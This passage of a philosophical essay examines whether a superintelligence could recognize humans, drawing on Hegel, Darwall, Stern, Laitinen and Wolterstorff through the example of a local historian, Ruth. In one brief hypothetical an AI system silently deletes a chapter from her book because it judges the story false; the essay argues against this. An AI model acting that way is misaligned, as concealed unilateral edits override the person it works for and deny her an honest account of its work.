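On this reading, the system would have to give Ruth a role in which her judgment settles something. It might give her the final say on what goes into her book, or accept her account of the towpath in 1970 as a witness's testimony. It could do this without pretending she is as clever as it is.

But "servant" is also a role. A master who praises a good footman recognizes him *as a footman*, and it would be strange if Hegel thought only that kind of recognition was missing. So the role has to include some say, and even then it may be the wrong role. Moyar's (2009) review of *The Blackwell Guide to Hegel's Phenomenology of Spirit*, which includes Neuhouser's essay, explains that Neuhouser starts from the idea of a self-conception, "a description under which a subject values itself". The figures in Hegel's story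 value themselves as independent and sovereign. If Ruth mainly values herself as a local historian, a critic far above her can confirm that description, probably better than an equal could. But if she values herself as someone who runs her own life, praise for her footnotes doesn't confirm that description.

### Each can hold the other to account

A more demanding reading requires both sides to have second-personal authority, which is the authority to make claims on each other. Ruth had this authority over the man in the queue. In Darwall's terms, the two must meet from the second-person standpoint, the point of view people take when they make such claims. In *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, he calls a reason that depends on this authority a second-personal reason.

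In 3:16 AM's *From the Second Person*, Darwall uses the interview itself as an everyday example. The interviewer had the standing to invite him, but not to send a long list of questions out of the blue and expect answers. By accepting the invitation, Darwall gave the interviewer the standing to send the questions and to *expect* answers, which is more than predicting them. He thinks such dealings presuppose the same shared authority that resentment and blame do.

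Suppose Ruth asks the system to tidy her references, and it quietly drops a chapter about a drowning because it thinks the story is false. She finds out and demands to know why. For Darwall, the system has to answer because she is entitled to an answer, not just because it predicts that an explanation will calm her down. So it should have told her about the chapter even if she would never have noticed. And since it is her book, she can tell the system to put the chapter back, even if it is right about the drowning.

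The system would also have to be willing to hold *her* to account. If she lied to it about where she found a document, it would have to be able to treat the lie as a wrong against itself or her readers. A system that excused everything she did because it expected nothing better from a human would be pleasant to live with, but it would be treating her as most people treat a toddler.

The system also could not write the rules for both of them. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Second-Person Standpoint*, which discusses Darwall's 2006 book, explains that the moral community's demands are not supposed to come from an alien authority. Each member also makes those demands of herself, from a standpoint she shares with everyone else. Instructions that Ruth could never help frame or question would not count as such demands, however kind and good they were.

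Stern notes that officers and soldiers can make claims on each other without having equal authority, though he allows that one could argue for equality where the claims are moral. That seems about right for Ruth. The system could have much more authority than she does over how to treat her pneumonia, but equal authority over whether either may lie to the other.

Darwall's argument doesn't show that a superintelligence *must* treat people in this way. Korsgaard (2007), in *Autonomy and the Second Person Within*, points out that Darwall means it to cover every genuine attempt to give a second-personal reason, including non-moral demands. But it covers only those who make such attempts. A human employer has to ask people to turn up on Monday, whereas a superintelligence might get whatever it wanted by prediction, persuasion and careful arrangement, without demanding anything of anyone. It would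 then have presupposed nothing about Ruth's authority. If she has this authority anyway, the system wrongs her by ignoring it, but it doesn't contradict itself.

A contrast in Khurana (2021) makes this gap more worrying. Theorists of the second person look for the relevant norms in what people presuppose when they address each other, whereas recognition theorists think that social struggles produce norms of recognition. Workers could strike and colonized peoples could rebel. If recognition theorists are right, people who had no means of struggling against a superior would have a hard time establishing new norms, and might have to rely on those the superior had already accepted.

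### Each needs the other's recognition as an equal

Kojève's demand for recognition as an equal by an equal is the strictest of the three. Ruth and the system must each want the other's recognition and see the other as an equal. The system wouldn't meet this demand just by giving Ruth a say, or even by answering to her.

A superintelligence couldn't meet this condition just by deciding to behave well, because nobody can decide to need something. Its makers might build the need in, but a system that craved Ruth's approval would have a motive to flatter her, so meeting the condition could easily make it less sincere. Need doesn't guarantee decent treatment either, since Hegel's master badly needed the servant's recognition and still mistreated him.

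"As an equal" is also ambiguous. If it means equal in ability, the system would have to believe something false. But it could also mean equal in legal standing. An excerpt in *Hegel on the Master-Slave Relation* (Cambridge University Press, 2014) argues, citing Hegel's later *Philosophy of Right*, that slavery has to give way to legal relations between equal "persons". Two parties to a contract can be equal in this sense even if one is a genius and the other isn't. Ruth and the system could in principle be equal in the same way, provided that the same rules bind both of them, and this wouldn't depend on either needing the other's good opinion.

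So the strict reading is too demanding. Most people would consider it an advantage that a judge, doctor or teacher doesn't need our approval, and we don't usually doubt that such people can recognize us. The reading is right that need gave the weaker party some leverage, but that is a reason to worry about power, and it would be clearer to say so than to build need into the definition of recognition.

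### Recognition without authority

Stern argues that, in Hegel's sense, one person can fully recognize another without granting them any second-personal authority. So on Stern's reading, Hegel would not consider accountability central to recognition, even though the discussion above might suggest that it is.

His main evidence is a passage several hundred pages after the master and servant, where Hegel describes two figures who finally achieve mutual recognition. One has acted on his own conscience and broken the accepted rules. The other, who keeps to the rules, accuses him of wickedness and hypocrisy. The accused man comes to see that his judge is no better than he is. He confesses, and expects the judge to confess in return. The judge refuses, and Hegel calls him "the hard heart". The two forgive each other only when that heart breaks.

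Many readers think that the confessing man and the judge end up accepting each other's right to judge. Molly Farneth, whose 2017 book Stern discusses, says they recognize one another as "loci of authority and accountability". Stern replies that this mixes up two kinds of forgiveness. In one, the forgiver has authority over the other person and chooses not to use it, as when a creditor cancels a debt (my example, not Stern's). In the other, she forgives because she realizes that she might have done the same, and so is in no position to judge. Stern thinks Hegel means the second kind. On his reading, the confessing man expects the judge to stop being a judge and admit that they are alike, rather than to be lenient.

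On this view, the two figures recognize each other as fellow sinners. They still see each other as persons, since we could hardly call an animal or a god a sinner. Each can think that the other did wrong and is open to judgment without thinking that the other must answer to him for it. Stern reads the master and servant similarly. He follows Kojève in thinking that each fighter wants the other to see that he is more than an animal, and disagrees with commentators such as Terry Pinkard, who see a fight over whose projects have authority.

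If Stern is right, a superintelligence could recognize Ruth in Hegel's sense without being answerable to her. But in his central example, the two figures recognize each other through their likeness, and a system that never did wrong couldn't honestly say to Ruth, "I might have done the same." It would be more like the higher authority that Hegel introduces at this point, which stands above both sinners and, in Stern's account, can assure them of forgiveness partly because it appears in human form. A superintelligence with a record of serious mistakes might be better able to recognize Ruth in this way than a faultless one.

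Stern doesn't think confession is the only route to recognition. He takes Hegelian recognition to mean being seen for who you are, as a complete individual, and suggests that we may find it more readily in love than in respect. The hard-hearted judge fails because he sees only the offense, and the master because he sees only a tool. Likeness seems less essential to this kind of recognition. A system that had read everything Ruth ever wrote, and listened to her for years, might see more of her than her neighbors do. But it might know all this only as facts that help it predict her, and then it would have the master's fault despite knowing so much about her.

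Stern's argument has a more serious limit in Ruth's case. In Hegel's scene, *both* figures give up the claim to judge. A superintelligence that kept making decisions for people while explaining that true recognition has nothing to do with authority would not have given up that claim. Stern shows, I think convincingly, that accountability isn't part of every kind of recognition. But Ruth may still lack something if the system can overrule her and she can't call it to account.

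### What adequate regard would include

Laitinen contrasts the mutuality insight with what he calls the adequate-regard insight. People want others to treat them properly in light of all the features that matter about them, not only to classify them as recognizers. A man in great pain wants help with the pain, and assuring him that his opinions carry weight would be a poor response.

These two insights lie behind the narrow and wide senses of recognition, and Laitinen reconciles them by distinguishing recognizing someone from successfully giving and getting recognition. Suppose the system gives Ruth's interests their full weight from the day it is switched on, but for the first year she takes it for a search engine. The system recognizes her throughout that year, but she does not get recognition from it until she sees it as capable of giving recognition.

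Adequate regard is a harder standard for a superintelligence than it looks. It requires nothing in return, but it must cover *everything* about Ruth that matters. In a paper on misrecognition, Laitinen describes it as sensitivity to anything that has significance or value, has a normative status or "poses claims". Ruth poses claims. She can object, forgive, make promises and hold others to theirs. If these abilities give her a status that others ought to respect, a system that looked after her health and happiness perfectly but treated her objections as symptoms would fall well short of adequate regard.

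So the further reason for reciprocity that Ruth's case needed may be a fact about Ruth. The system ought to count her judgment because her judgment has authority, and regard that ignored this would be inaccurate. The requirement no longer depends on what the superior wants, as it did with Hegel's master. Ruth's authority also explains why a superior can recognize a horse without caring what the horse thinks of the superior's decisions, but can't recognize Ruth that way. Someone who doubts that humans would keep any such authority beside a superintelligence will reject the argument, but that is a disagreement about what humans are owed, and calling recognition "mutual" won't settle it.

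### When humans are nominally in charge

So far we have assumed that the superintelligence is superior in every respect. At least for a time, it is more likely that AI systems will do most of the work, and do it better than people could, while people own them and give the orders. The AI systems would then be people's servants despite their superior ability.

In P. G. Wodehouse's comic novels, Bertie Wooster employs a valet, Jeeves, who is far cleverer than he is, and badly wants Jeeves to approve of his clothes. Wooster has the opposite problem to Hegel's master, since he trusts Jeeves's judgment more than his own. Jeeves's approval is worth having partly because he can withhold it. Jeeves objects to a white dinner jacket, and in one novel he resigns because Wooster won't stop playing the banjolele.

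An AI system that people own, and can retrain if it displeases them, is less able than Jeeves to give them recognition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the slave's recognition is inadequate because he doesn't count as "an autonomous and competent judge". The system would be extremely competent, but its owners would have reason to doubt that it was autonomous. They would be making a mistake close to the king's, because they would be asking for an honest opinion from something they had shaped to please them.

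Stern has an argument for reciprocity that applies here too. If I​ see someone only as a means to my ends, he argues, I​ can't expect them to see me as anything more than the person who uses them. A slaveholder who thinks of a man purely as a slave has left himself no way of understanding how that man could see him as an individual. In the same way, someone who insists that the system is just a tool, and then feels warmed when it tells him he is a remarkable person, holds two views that don't fit together. He can avoid this by giving up either one. (Whether such a system can recognize anyone in the first place is a separate question.)

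Gertz (2016), in *The Master/iSlave Dialectic*, suggests that people already tend to stop treating machines as tools. He draws on the philosopher Don Ihde to argue that a technological object can take the place of "the other" in Hegel's account, and he cites soldiers who name their robots, protect them and risk their lives for them. He concludes that when we misrecognize others, human or technological, we misrecognize ourselves. The soldiers' behavior shows that people can give something like recognition to a machine, but not that they get any back, and a soldier who dies for a bomb-disposal robot may have misjudged what it was. Gertz's conclusion still has some force in the mixed case, because an owner who misunderstands what his system can do will probably also misunderstand how much control he still has.

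In "The tragedy of the master" (2015), the Belgian philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argues that the trouble with automation is that we remain masters, not that robots will enslave us, as people usually fear. Like Hegel's master, we come to depend on something else to deal with the world for us. He thinks this threatens to leave us vulnerable, alienated and automated ourselves. Hegel's servant learned what he could do through his work, and people lose that too if machines do the work.

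The masters still have to monitor the machines, but Coeckelbergh doesn't count monitoring as work, which he defines as mixing one's labor with nature. Repairing a machine does count. A surgeon who operates through a robot is somewhere in between, because much of the action is still hers. The definition is too narrow, since it is hard to see what Ruth mixed with nature during six years in the archives. But the distinction between monitoring and working doesn't depend on it. If the system had written the canal book and Ruth had approved each chapter, she would have been in charge throughout but would have had very little to be proud of when someone praised it.

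Coeckelbergh then questions his own argument, including the habit of describing machines as slaves. He still finds the comparison useful because it raises questions about relations between people, such as who holds power over automated work and what happens to those who lose their jobs to it. Some people would own these systems and many would not, so humans as a whole would not be in charge of them. The owners, like Wood's privileged caste, could get all the recognition they wanted from one another.

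## Can a superior's regard create standing, or only acknowledge it?

A system that treats Ruth's objections as symptoms misjudges her only if she already has the authority to object. Some recognition theorists would say she lacks this authority until somebody recognizes her. If they are right, a superior's regard could give people standing they didn't have before, and we would have much more to hope for and fear from that regard.

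### Making a person or knowing one

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the generation model as person "making" and the response model as person "knowing". If recognition is a kind of knowing, there are reasons to recognize Ruth before anyone does, whereas if it is a kind of making, the reasons to treat her in certain ways exist only once someone recognizes her.

Laitinen (2002) defends the response model in *Interpersonal recognition*. He argues that due recognition responds to a person's valuable features, and that recognition can't be the source of all our reasons.

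Laitinen's main argument for this is moral, and he sets it out in detail in *Sorting Out Aspects of Personhood* (2007). If having a right just means that others recognize you as having it, then a society that has never recognized some group does its members no wrong, because they have no rights to violate. We might try to repair this by requiring people to stay consistent with their past commitments. But then members of a community of committed racists would be at fault only when they treated the group decently. Laitinen concludes that moral requirements must come from something other than how people actually respond to each other. The obvious candidate is people's capacities, such as self-consciousness, free choice and rich emotional lives. He summarizes his view as C → N → R, meaning that capacities ground normative requirements, and recognition is an adequate response to those requirements.

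In *Primary Recognition and Secondary Recognition*, Ikäheimo says that Honneth also treats recognition as a response to existing values. Ikäheimo himself thinks that recognition comes first, because only creatures who love and respect one another have values and norms. If a man cared about nobody, including himself, we could tell him that other people are useful, but this would give him no reason to care about them for their own sake. We could tell him that they matter for their own sake, but he would want to know why, and we could only repeat ourselves. Ikäheimo concludes that things have intrinsic value only within the outlook of someone who loves. He thinks that moral norms depend on people in a similar way. A ban on killing the innocent is only the content of a *possible* norm until a society collectively acknowledges it.

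The example shows at most that we can't argue someone into caring. There may still be something for him to care about, just as an orchestra can be playing a tune that no argument will make a tone-deaf man hear.

Ikäheimo also concedes much to the response model. He distinguishes "real" personhood from "status" personhood. Ruth has real personhood because her life can go well or badly, she is rational and she contributes to other people's good. These facts give her claims on others, and love, respect and gratitude are responses to those claims. By responding, people give her the status of someone whose life matters to them, who helps to make their shared norms and whom they have reason to thank. So a system that loved Ruth would give her a new status in its eyes, but she would already have had a claim to be loved.

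Robert Brandom holds a purer version of the generation model. In the lectures *Recollection and Recognition* (2019), he attributes to Hegel the view that people's attitudes create normative statuses, such as commitments and entitlements, but only when other people's attitudes complement them in the right way. Brandom's model therefore requires recognition in both directions, so even if the generation model is right, a superior may not be able to give us standing on its own.

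### How Laitinen combines the models

Laitinen accepts part of the generation model. Children develop the capacities of a person only if other people interact with them and recognize them, so recognition helps to make persons. His scheme applies first to a baby's potential, which gives others a duty to help her develop, and they recognize that potential by helping her. It applies again once she has acquired the capacities themselves, which ground a person's full moral claims. A superintelligence that brought up a child well could contribute to her standing as a teacher does, by helping her become able to think and choose. She would keep those abilities even if it later lost interest in her.

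He also thinks that nobody is a person in the fullest sense without some recognition. Someone whom everybody shuns has the same moral claims as anyone else, but lacks part of what it is to live as a person. The philosopher Daniel Dennett treats both capacities and recognition as conditions of being a person, and then gives moral status to persons. On that view an unrecognized person has no moral status, so the racist who refuses to recognize someone again does them no wrong. Laitinen avoids this by grounding moral status in capacities alone and requiring recognition only for full personhood.

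Finally, he points out that "recognition" has another sense, in which a state recognizes someone as a citizen by granting her citizenship. This does create new rights and duties, as do the rules that make someone a priest, an officer or the legal owner of a house. But these rights and duties add to the basic moral requirements, which don't depend on anyone granting them.

This division seems right. If recognition alone were enough to make something a person, then, strangely, even stones could be persons, as Laitinen notes. A superintelligence could turn the pebbles on Ruth's towpath into persons just by deciding to treat them as persons.

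### Plato's question

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Euthyphro proposes that the pious is whatever all the gods love. Socrates asks whether the gods love it because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it.

Philosophers usually direct this question at the theory that God's commands make acts right. As the reference article *Euthyphro Dilemma* points out, it applies equally to theories that appeal to God's intentions, desires or emotions. It also applies to a superintelligence's regard for Ruth:

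- If the system values Ruth because she has worth, then she already had that worth, and its regard didn't create it.
- If Ruth has worth because the system values her, then her worth gave it no reason to value her rather than a pebble. She would also lose her worth if it stopped.

If a superior's regard creates standing, the superior might grant it arbitrarily or later take it back. These worries are separate, since a superior could choose at random and never change its mind, or choose for good reasons and change its mind later. Some kinds of standing plainly exist because somebody confers them, and neither worry is serious for these.

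### Knights, citizens and umpires

Nobody is a knight before the monarch makes him one. The choice can be fairly arbitrary, and the monarch can reverse it. In 1979 Margaret Thatcher publicly named the art historian Anthony Blunt as a former Soviet spy, and the Queen stripped him of his knighthood. He was no longer a knight, but it would still have been wrong to assault him.

In *Categories We Live By* (2018), the philosopher Ásta gives a general account of properties like this, which she calls conferred. For each one, we can ask who confers it, how and when they do it, and what feature they are trying to track. In baseball, a pitch counts as a strike because the umpire calls it one, but the umpire is trying to track where the ball went. So a conferred status need not be arbitrary. The batter can complain about a bad call because the ball's path doesn't depend on the call.

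It is hard to see why Ruth would need the system to rule that "humans count" in order to have moral status. Baseball needs an umpire because the players have to agree on a score and get on with the game. The system would base its ruling on something about Ruth, perhaps that she can suffer or make plans, but her ability to suffer is already a reason not to hurt her.

Conferral also requires someone with the power to confer. A stranger can't make Ruth a dame, whatever ceremony he performs. *From Subordination, through Autonomy, to Mutual Recognition* (Brandom, 2015) describes how early modern philosophers tried to explain this power, mostly by asking what gives God the right to command humans. In the traditional picture, a superior creates obligations by commanding inferiors, and who is superior to whom is simply a fact about the world. Thomas Hobbes thought God's right to command came from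 his irresistible power. John Locke thought it came from his having created us, while Richard Cumberland added that God wishes us well. Samuel Pufendorf held that strength is never enough by itself, and that the superior must also have done us some extraordinary good or have our consent.

Leibniz pointed out in 1706 that if a superior needs a *right* to command, and not just the power to punish, its own commands can't be the source of that right without circularity. At least one normative status must therefore come from something other than a superior's command.

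A superintelligence might have the power Hobbes had in mind, but that would only explain why people obeyed it. Locke's argument would give humans authority over the superintelligence, since they would have created it. A superintelligence might well be benevolent, as Cumberland required, and it might do us extraordinary good, for instance by curing cancer. We would then owe it great gratitude, but that wouldn't entitle it to decide our standing, just as saving a village doesn't entitle a doctor to decide who belongs to it.

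Consent is a more promising explanation of how a superior could confer social standing. If people agreed that a superintelligence should decide applications for citizenship, its decisions would make people citizens, just as an official's decisions do now. But this works only if the people who agreed already had the standing to agree, which the system can't have given them. So even the best explanation depends on people already having some authority of their own.

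### Wolterstorff's argument from God's love

The most serious attempt to show that a superior's regard could give people *moral* worth comes from Nicholas Wolterstorff, an American Christian philosopher. His book *Justice: Rights and Wrongs* (2008) defends the argument at length, and Wolterstorff (2009), in *Can Human Rights Survive Secularization?*, gives a short version. It goes roughly like this:

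1. A right is a legitimate claim to treatment that befits one's worth.
2. Every human being has human rights, including newborns, people with advanced dementia and people with severe mental impairments from birth.
3. So something must give every human being a worth greater than any animal's.
4. No human capacity does this, and neither does having a human nature.
5. If God loves every human being equally and permanently, this love gives each of them great worth.
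6. So if there is such a God, his love can ground human rights.

The first step is meant to explain why we have a right to some good things and not to others. Wolterstorff would love the Rijksmuseum to give him Rembrandt's *The Jewish Bride*, but the museum doesn't wrong him by keeping it. A student who has done excellent work does have a right to an A, because a lower grade wouldn't befit the worth she has acquired.

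He supports the fourth step with what he calls a seesaw. Suppose we start with the capacity to act for reasons, as Kant did. Some of the higher mammals seem to have it too, so we raise the bar to the ability to form, follow and revise a plan for one's life. This excludes the animals, but it also excludes infants and many people with Alzheimer's disease. We can include them by counting anyone who has had the ability or will have it when they mature, but this still leaves out people with severe impairments from birth. To include everyone, we have to count any member of a species whose healthy adults have the ability. That property is so minimal that it gives its owner little worth, and a chimpanzee's actual ability to act for reasons is more impressive.

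Wolterstorff thinks an appeal to human nature fails for a similar reason. He would choose a working Ford over a broken BMW, and if a car will never run, he thinks its excellent design is no reason to save it from the scrapyard.

God's love avoids the seesaw because a person needn't be able to do anything to receive it. Wolterstorff explicitly calls his argument hypothetical, as The Immanent Frame's *Not a foundation but a raft* points out, and he doesn't claim to have shown that God exists or loves everyone. This makes the argument easier to apply to a superintelligence, because we can ask whether love from *any* superior being could bestow worth.

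Many philosophers would reject the second or third step, or look for a better account of capacities. But the fifth step matters most here because it alone connects a superior's regard with human worth.

### The stuffed animal

Wolterstorff needs a kind of love that can itself give someone worth, and not every kind can. *Against Wolterstorff's Theistic Attempt to Ground Human Rights* (Redmond, 2017) explains how Wolterstorff distinguishes the kinds. If we love something because it attracts us, we are responding to worth it already has. Benevolence can improve someone's life, but only through what the benevolent person does, since a meal helps a hungry man whether or not it was given out of love.

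Wolterstorff originally chose attachment as the relevant kind of love. A boy called Nathan loves an ugly stuffed animal. He knows that it is ugly and that other toys are nicer, but he has bonded with this one. His love isn't a response to any excellence in the toy, so it at least seems able to give the toy a worth it didn't already have.

First Things' *Righting Wrongs and Wronging Rights*, a review of the 2008 book, reports that the philosopher Paul Weithman compared this argument to *The Velveteen Rabbit*, Margery Williams's children's story about a toy rabbit. The Prindle Institute, which recommends the story for philosophical discussion, quotes the old toy horse who tells the rabbit that "Real isn't how you are made". Toys become Real when a child loves them for a long time. (The horse adds later that a toy that has become Real can never become unreal again.)

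Weithman (2009), in *God's Velveteen Rabbit*, doubts that Wolterstorff can explain why violating someone's rights wrongs *that person*. If somebody burned Nathan's stuffed animal out of spite, he would wrong Nathan but not the toy, however much Nathan loved it. Similarly, if God is attached to Ruth, anyone who hurts her may wrong God, but it doesn't follow that he wrongs her.

According to Redmond, Wolterstorff came to accept that attachment has this defect. The defect is also serious when the attachment is a superintelligence's. If that attachment were all that protected Ruth, her attacker would owe an apology to the superintelligence and nothing to her.

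### The king's friend

Wolterstorff then proposed a different kind of love, the desire for friendship. In his example, a good and popular monarch who is lonely befriends a few of his subjects, and they feel honored. Wolterstorff argues that to honor someone is to bestow worth on them. His evidence is that other people can now wrong them in a new way. If an envious neighbor sneers "Big deal!" at the friendship, he snubs the person the king has chosen. Wolterstorff thinks this would be impossible if the king's choice hadn't changed that person's worth. In the same way, God honors all human beings by wanting to be friends with them. Crocodiles don't get this honor, because it isn't in their nature to be persons, and so they can't be God's friends.

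Redmond, who calls the king's friend James, raises two objections. In one, the king doesn't want to be friends with James, but James and his neighbor both mistakenly believe he does. The neighbor's "Big deal!" seems to wrong James in the same way, although the king has bestowed nothing on him. So the wrong doesn't seem to depend on the king's regard.

Redmond also objects that James might acquire a new way of being wronged without acquiring any new worth. If James had won a car and was excited about it, sneering at him would also be wrong, but nobody thinks the car raised his worth as a human being. The neighbor wrongs James in both cases because he shows contempt for something good in the life of a person who *already* has worth.

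Someone could reply to the first objection that mocking a real honor and mocking a man who thinks he has one are different wrongs. Redmond notes that a lot depends on how we count ways of being wronged. The second objection is harder to answer. Redmond claims only to have removed Wolterstorff's reason for thinking that God's love bestows worth, not to have proved that it doesn't. But without that reason, the fifth step has no support.

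### Can an honor dignify us?

The best reply is probably in Ballard's *Incarnational Human Dignity* (2024), though he defends a different honor and answers a different critic. Ballard argues that God dignified all human beings by taking on human nature in Jesus. He imagines that Abraham Lincoln is about to sign the Emancipation Proclamation when his pen breaks, and he borrows yours. You would be proud of this for the rest of your life. It would be an honor even if Lincoln had picked your pen at random from several, so an honor can be real even when it is arbitrary.

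Ballard is responding to a version of Plato's dilemma that Jordan Wessling raised against Wolterstorff. The student blogger Wollen explains it in *Does God Ground Human Rights?* Either God has to want every human being's friendship, or he could have left some out. If he has to, then something about humans must require it, and that feature could ground their dignity without God's help. If he could have left some out, then he could have left out newborns, who would then have had no dignity.

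Ballard answers that God could have a reason to choose us even if we weren't already worth much. Ballard says he might pick up a battered desk from the roadside because he could make it beautiful by sanding and refinishing it. In the same way, God can respond to what humans could become. If this potential is worth something, humans have two sources of dignity, which Ballard doesn't see as a problem.

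This answers the charge that God's choice must be arbitrary or superfluous. But the desk becomes valuable because someone sands it. If that person loved the desk but left it in the rain, it would still be battered. By Wolterstorff's own distinction, this is benevolence, which works through what the lover does, and a superintelligence could be benevolent in the same way by teaching or healing people. The pen example doesn't show that regard alone creates standing either. Lending Lincoln a pen gives you a wonderful story, but Redmond could say that it is another good thing in your life, like the car. Torturing you would have been just as wrong the day before you lent the pen.

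The strongest argument that a superior's regard can confer standing doesn't show that love or honor can create basic moral worth, even when they come from God.

### What a superintelligence would lack

Even a reader who finds Wolterstorff convincing can't simply put a superintelligence in God's place, because his argument relies on several things that are special to God.

- *Permanence.* God's love has to last, or human rights would come and go. Engineers could retrain a superintelligence or switch it off, and it might change its own goals.
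- *Reach.* God is supposed to love everyone who ever lives. A superintelligence would come into existence on a particular date, so if its regard were the source of human worth, nobody wronged an enslaved person in 1800.
- *Goodness.* Ballard points out that praise from a tyrant or a buffoon isn't much of an honor. We would therefore have to judge whether the system deserved our respect, by standards that it hadn't set.
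- *Independence of us.* Humans would have made the system and perhaps chosen whom it cares about. Our worth would then depend on a decision by its engineers.
- *Power over death.* In Wolterstorff's later version, as Wollen explains it, God can want the friendship of someone in a permanent coma because he can restore her abilities in the afterlife. A superintelligence might repair some injured brains, but it couldn't do anything for people who had already died.

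The equality of God's love raises a further difficulty. The Immanent Frame's essay asks why God would love everyone equally when people differ so much in how lovable they are. It suggests that these differences might be negligible to God, as the difference in speed between a racing cyclist and a child on a tricycle would be to someone moving at the speed of light. The differences between people might look negligible to a superintelligence too, but so might the difference between a human and a chimpanzee, and the system could treat everybody equally by giving them all very little weight.

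### If the superintelligence changed its mind

Suppose a superintelligence declares in March that human beings count, then retracts this in October, and nothing else about Ruth changes. How much did she gain in March, and how much did she lose in October?

Ruth's moral status stays the same. If someone beats her up in November, he wrongs her as much as he would have in April, or in February before the declaration. If the system's regard were the source of her moral status, he would wrong her only between March and October, which is very hard to believe. The system could then also end all its obligations to her by ceasing to care about her. A defender of conferral might reply that the declaration is irrevocable. This would protect Ruth in November, but it would still leave her without moral status in February.

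The declaration and the retraction might both be *evidence* about Ruth's moral status, since the system could have noticed something we had missed. But it could also be mistaken. It might be so different from us that it didn't see why our interests should matter to it, or it might think it outranked us. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Schwitzgebel (2026) describes three ways an AI could outrank us. It might have far more of whatever gives humans their standing, such as reason or the capacity for joy. It might have some other morally important property that we can't conceive of. Or it might split into a hundred copies and merge again, so that there was no clear answer to how many persons it was. Against the first possibility, he notes that we don't give more weight to people who are more rational or feel more joy, so there may be a threshold above which everyone counts equally. And even if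 an AI did count for more than Ruth, she could still count, just as most people think they matter more than a dog but that it is still wrong to kick one.

The system's view could, however, change Ruth's social standing a great deal. If the declaration were only an opinion, she would have the same legal rights in November as in February. But suppose people had let the system run the courts, the land registry and the pension office. The declaration could then give her rights that officials and neighbors honored, and the retraction could take them away. Social standing depends on acknowledgment, and Ikäheimo points out that some people's acknowledgment usually counts for more than others'. Here the system's acknowledgment might determine nearly all of Ruth's standing. If people still believed that the system had no right to cancel her pension, they would understand her grievance, but she might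 have no court to take it to. She could also rightly object that the system had wronged her, because she would still have her moral status after the retraction.

The effect on Ruth's self-respect would depend on how she understood the declaration. If she thought it *gave* her worth, she would have had reason to feel insecure from March onward, knowing that the system could take that worth back. If she took it as the opinion of a very good judge, she could ask in October why the system had changed its mind, and she might find the answer unconvincing. But she might also lose some self-respect along with her rights, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, express recognition publicly. If every office in town began to treat her as someone whose claims didn't count, she would find it harder to go on believing, correctly, that they did.

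## Can a superior's approval support self-respect and self-esteem?

Even if a superintelligence can't give Ruth moral worth, its approval might help her value herself, both by giving her evidence that her work or character is good and by making her feel acknowledged. Approval usually does both. For example, a friend who praises your cooking is judging the food and also showing that he is pleased with you. A chess engine, a program that analyzes chess positions, can give a player evidence that her moves are good without acknowledging her in this way.

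### A judge that doesn't notice you

A chess app on a phone can now easily beat a grandmaster, as *The Grandmaster* in the London Review of Books mentions. Suppose a club player gives up a rook because she thinks it will win her the game ten moves later. It does, and her clubmates say she was lucky. She then runs the game through an engine, which ranks the sacrifice above every other legal move. She now has better evidence that the sacrifice was sound than any human could give her, and she is delighted. But the engine hasn't acknowledged her, since it would have ranked the move just as highly if she had played it by accident.

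How much she learns from the engine's endorsement depends on how often it endorses unsound sacrifices. Suppose she thought her sacrifice had a 50 percent chance of being sound. If the engine endorses 95 percent of sound sacrifices and 5 percent of unsound ones, its endorsement should raise her confidence to 95 percent. If it instead endorses 60 percent of unsound ones, her confidence should rise only to about 61 percent.

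Chess.com explains in *How are moves classified?* that it labels a move "Brilliant" when a player finds a good piece sacrifice, but is more generous to newer players about what counts as a sacrifice. This may well encourage beginners to keep playing, but a beginner who knows about the allowance should take the label as weaker evidence that they played well than a master would.

People also seem to care who is judging them, even when the reward is the same. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, paid 208 people to write captions for 20 pictures, with a bonus for the best. They told about half that a graduate student would judge the captions, and the rest that ChatGPT would. Those writing for ChatGPT spent less time on each caption and wrote more, but their captions were worse for their length. They may have guessed that a machine rewards length. But we would expect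 the same result if people wanted a human reader to think well of them and cared little about ChatGPT's judgment.

### The pleasure of the inferior

The Christian writer C. S. Lewis (1949) defends wanting a superior's approval in the title sermon of *The Weight of Glory and Other Addresses*, which he preached in Oxford in June 1941. He says the Christian promise of glory used to put him off. If glory meant fame, it seemed competitive, and if it meant shining, he saw no point in becoming "a kind of living electric light bulb". Then he found that Milton, Samuel Johnson and Thomas Aquinas all took it to mean fame with God, or God's approval. He also remembered how openly a good child enjoys praise. He calls this enjoyment "the specific pleasure of the inferior", and says a pupil feels it before a teacher and a creature before its creator.

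Lewis expects someone to object that this makes heaven a place where people get patted on the back. He answers that the objection comes from pride. His own supposed humility had kept him from understanding the humblest pleasure there is. He admits that this pleasure soon turns into self-admiration, but he thinks he has noticed a very short moment beforehand when he is simply glad to have pleased someone he "rightly loved and rightly feared". He suggests that in heaven a soul who learns she has pleased God will keep that gladness without the vanity, and it will cure her "inferiority complex" for good.

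Part of his case doesn't depend on God. Earlier in the sermon he distinguishes rewards that have no natural connection with an activity from rewards that complete it. A man who marries for money is mercenary, but a man who marries for love is not, although he also gets what he wanted. In the same way, if Ruth wrote her book to get the canal's history right, her pleasure when a reader who can judge says that she did is natural and not vain.

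But this pleasure isn't self-respect. Lewis says the soul's joy has no taint of "self-approval". He also says dogs and horses enjoy praise as openly as children do, so the pleasure can't require a sense of being someone whose claims count. A person could feel it fully while believing she had no claims on the one she had pleased. It seems closer to the happiness of being loved, together with some self-esteem, since Lewis allows that if God is satisfied with the work, "the work may be satisfied with itself".

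Lewis's conditions also fit a superintelligence badly. He describes praise from those he had a duty to please, and ultimately from the being who created him. Ruth has no duty to please the system, and humans would have made it. His example of the pupil and the teacher still fits, because a pupil can rightly value a good teacher's praise without owing the teacher her existence. But Lewis also says that how God thinks of us is "infinitely more important" than how we think of God, and it would be dangerous to believe that about a machine.

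### Self-respect without an audience

Early in the sermon, Lewis blames Kant and the Stoics for the modern suspicion that it is bad to desire our own good. They are also the thinkers one would expect to disagree with him about approval.

Epictetus, a Stoic teacher who had been a slave, opens his *Handbook* by separating what is up to us, such as our judgments and desires, from what isn't, such as our bodies, property and reputation. If Ruth bases her worth on her reputation, she makes it depend on others, and her reputation with a superintelligence is no more up to her than her reputation with her neighbors. Epictetus did think that a relation to a superior should raise our opinion of ourselves. In the *Discourses* he says that if the emperor adopted you, your conceit would be unbearable, so knowing that you are a child of Zeus ought to make you at least a little proud. But he thought we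 are kin to Zeus because we have reason, and we have it whether or not Zeus is pleased with us.

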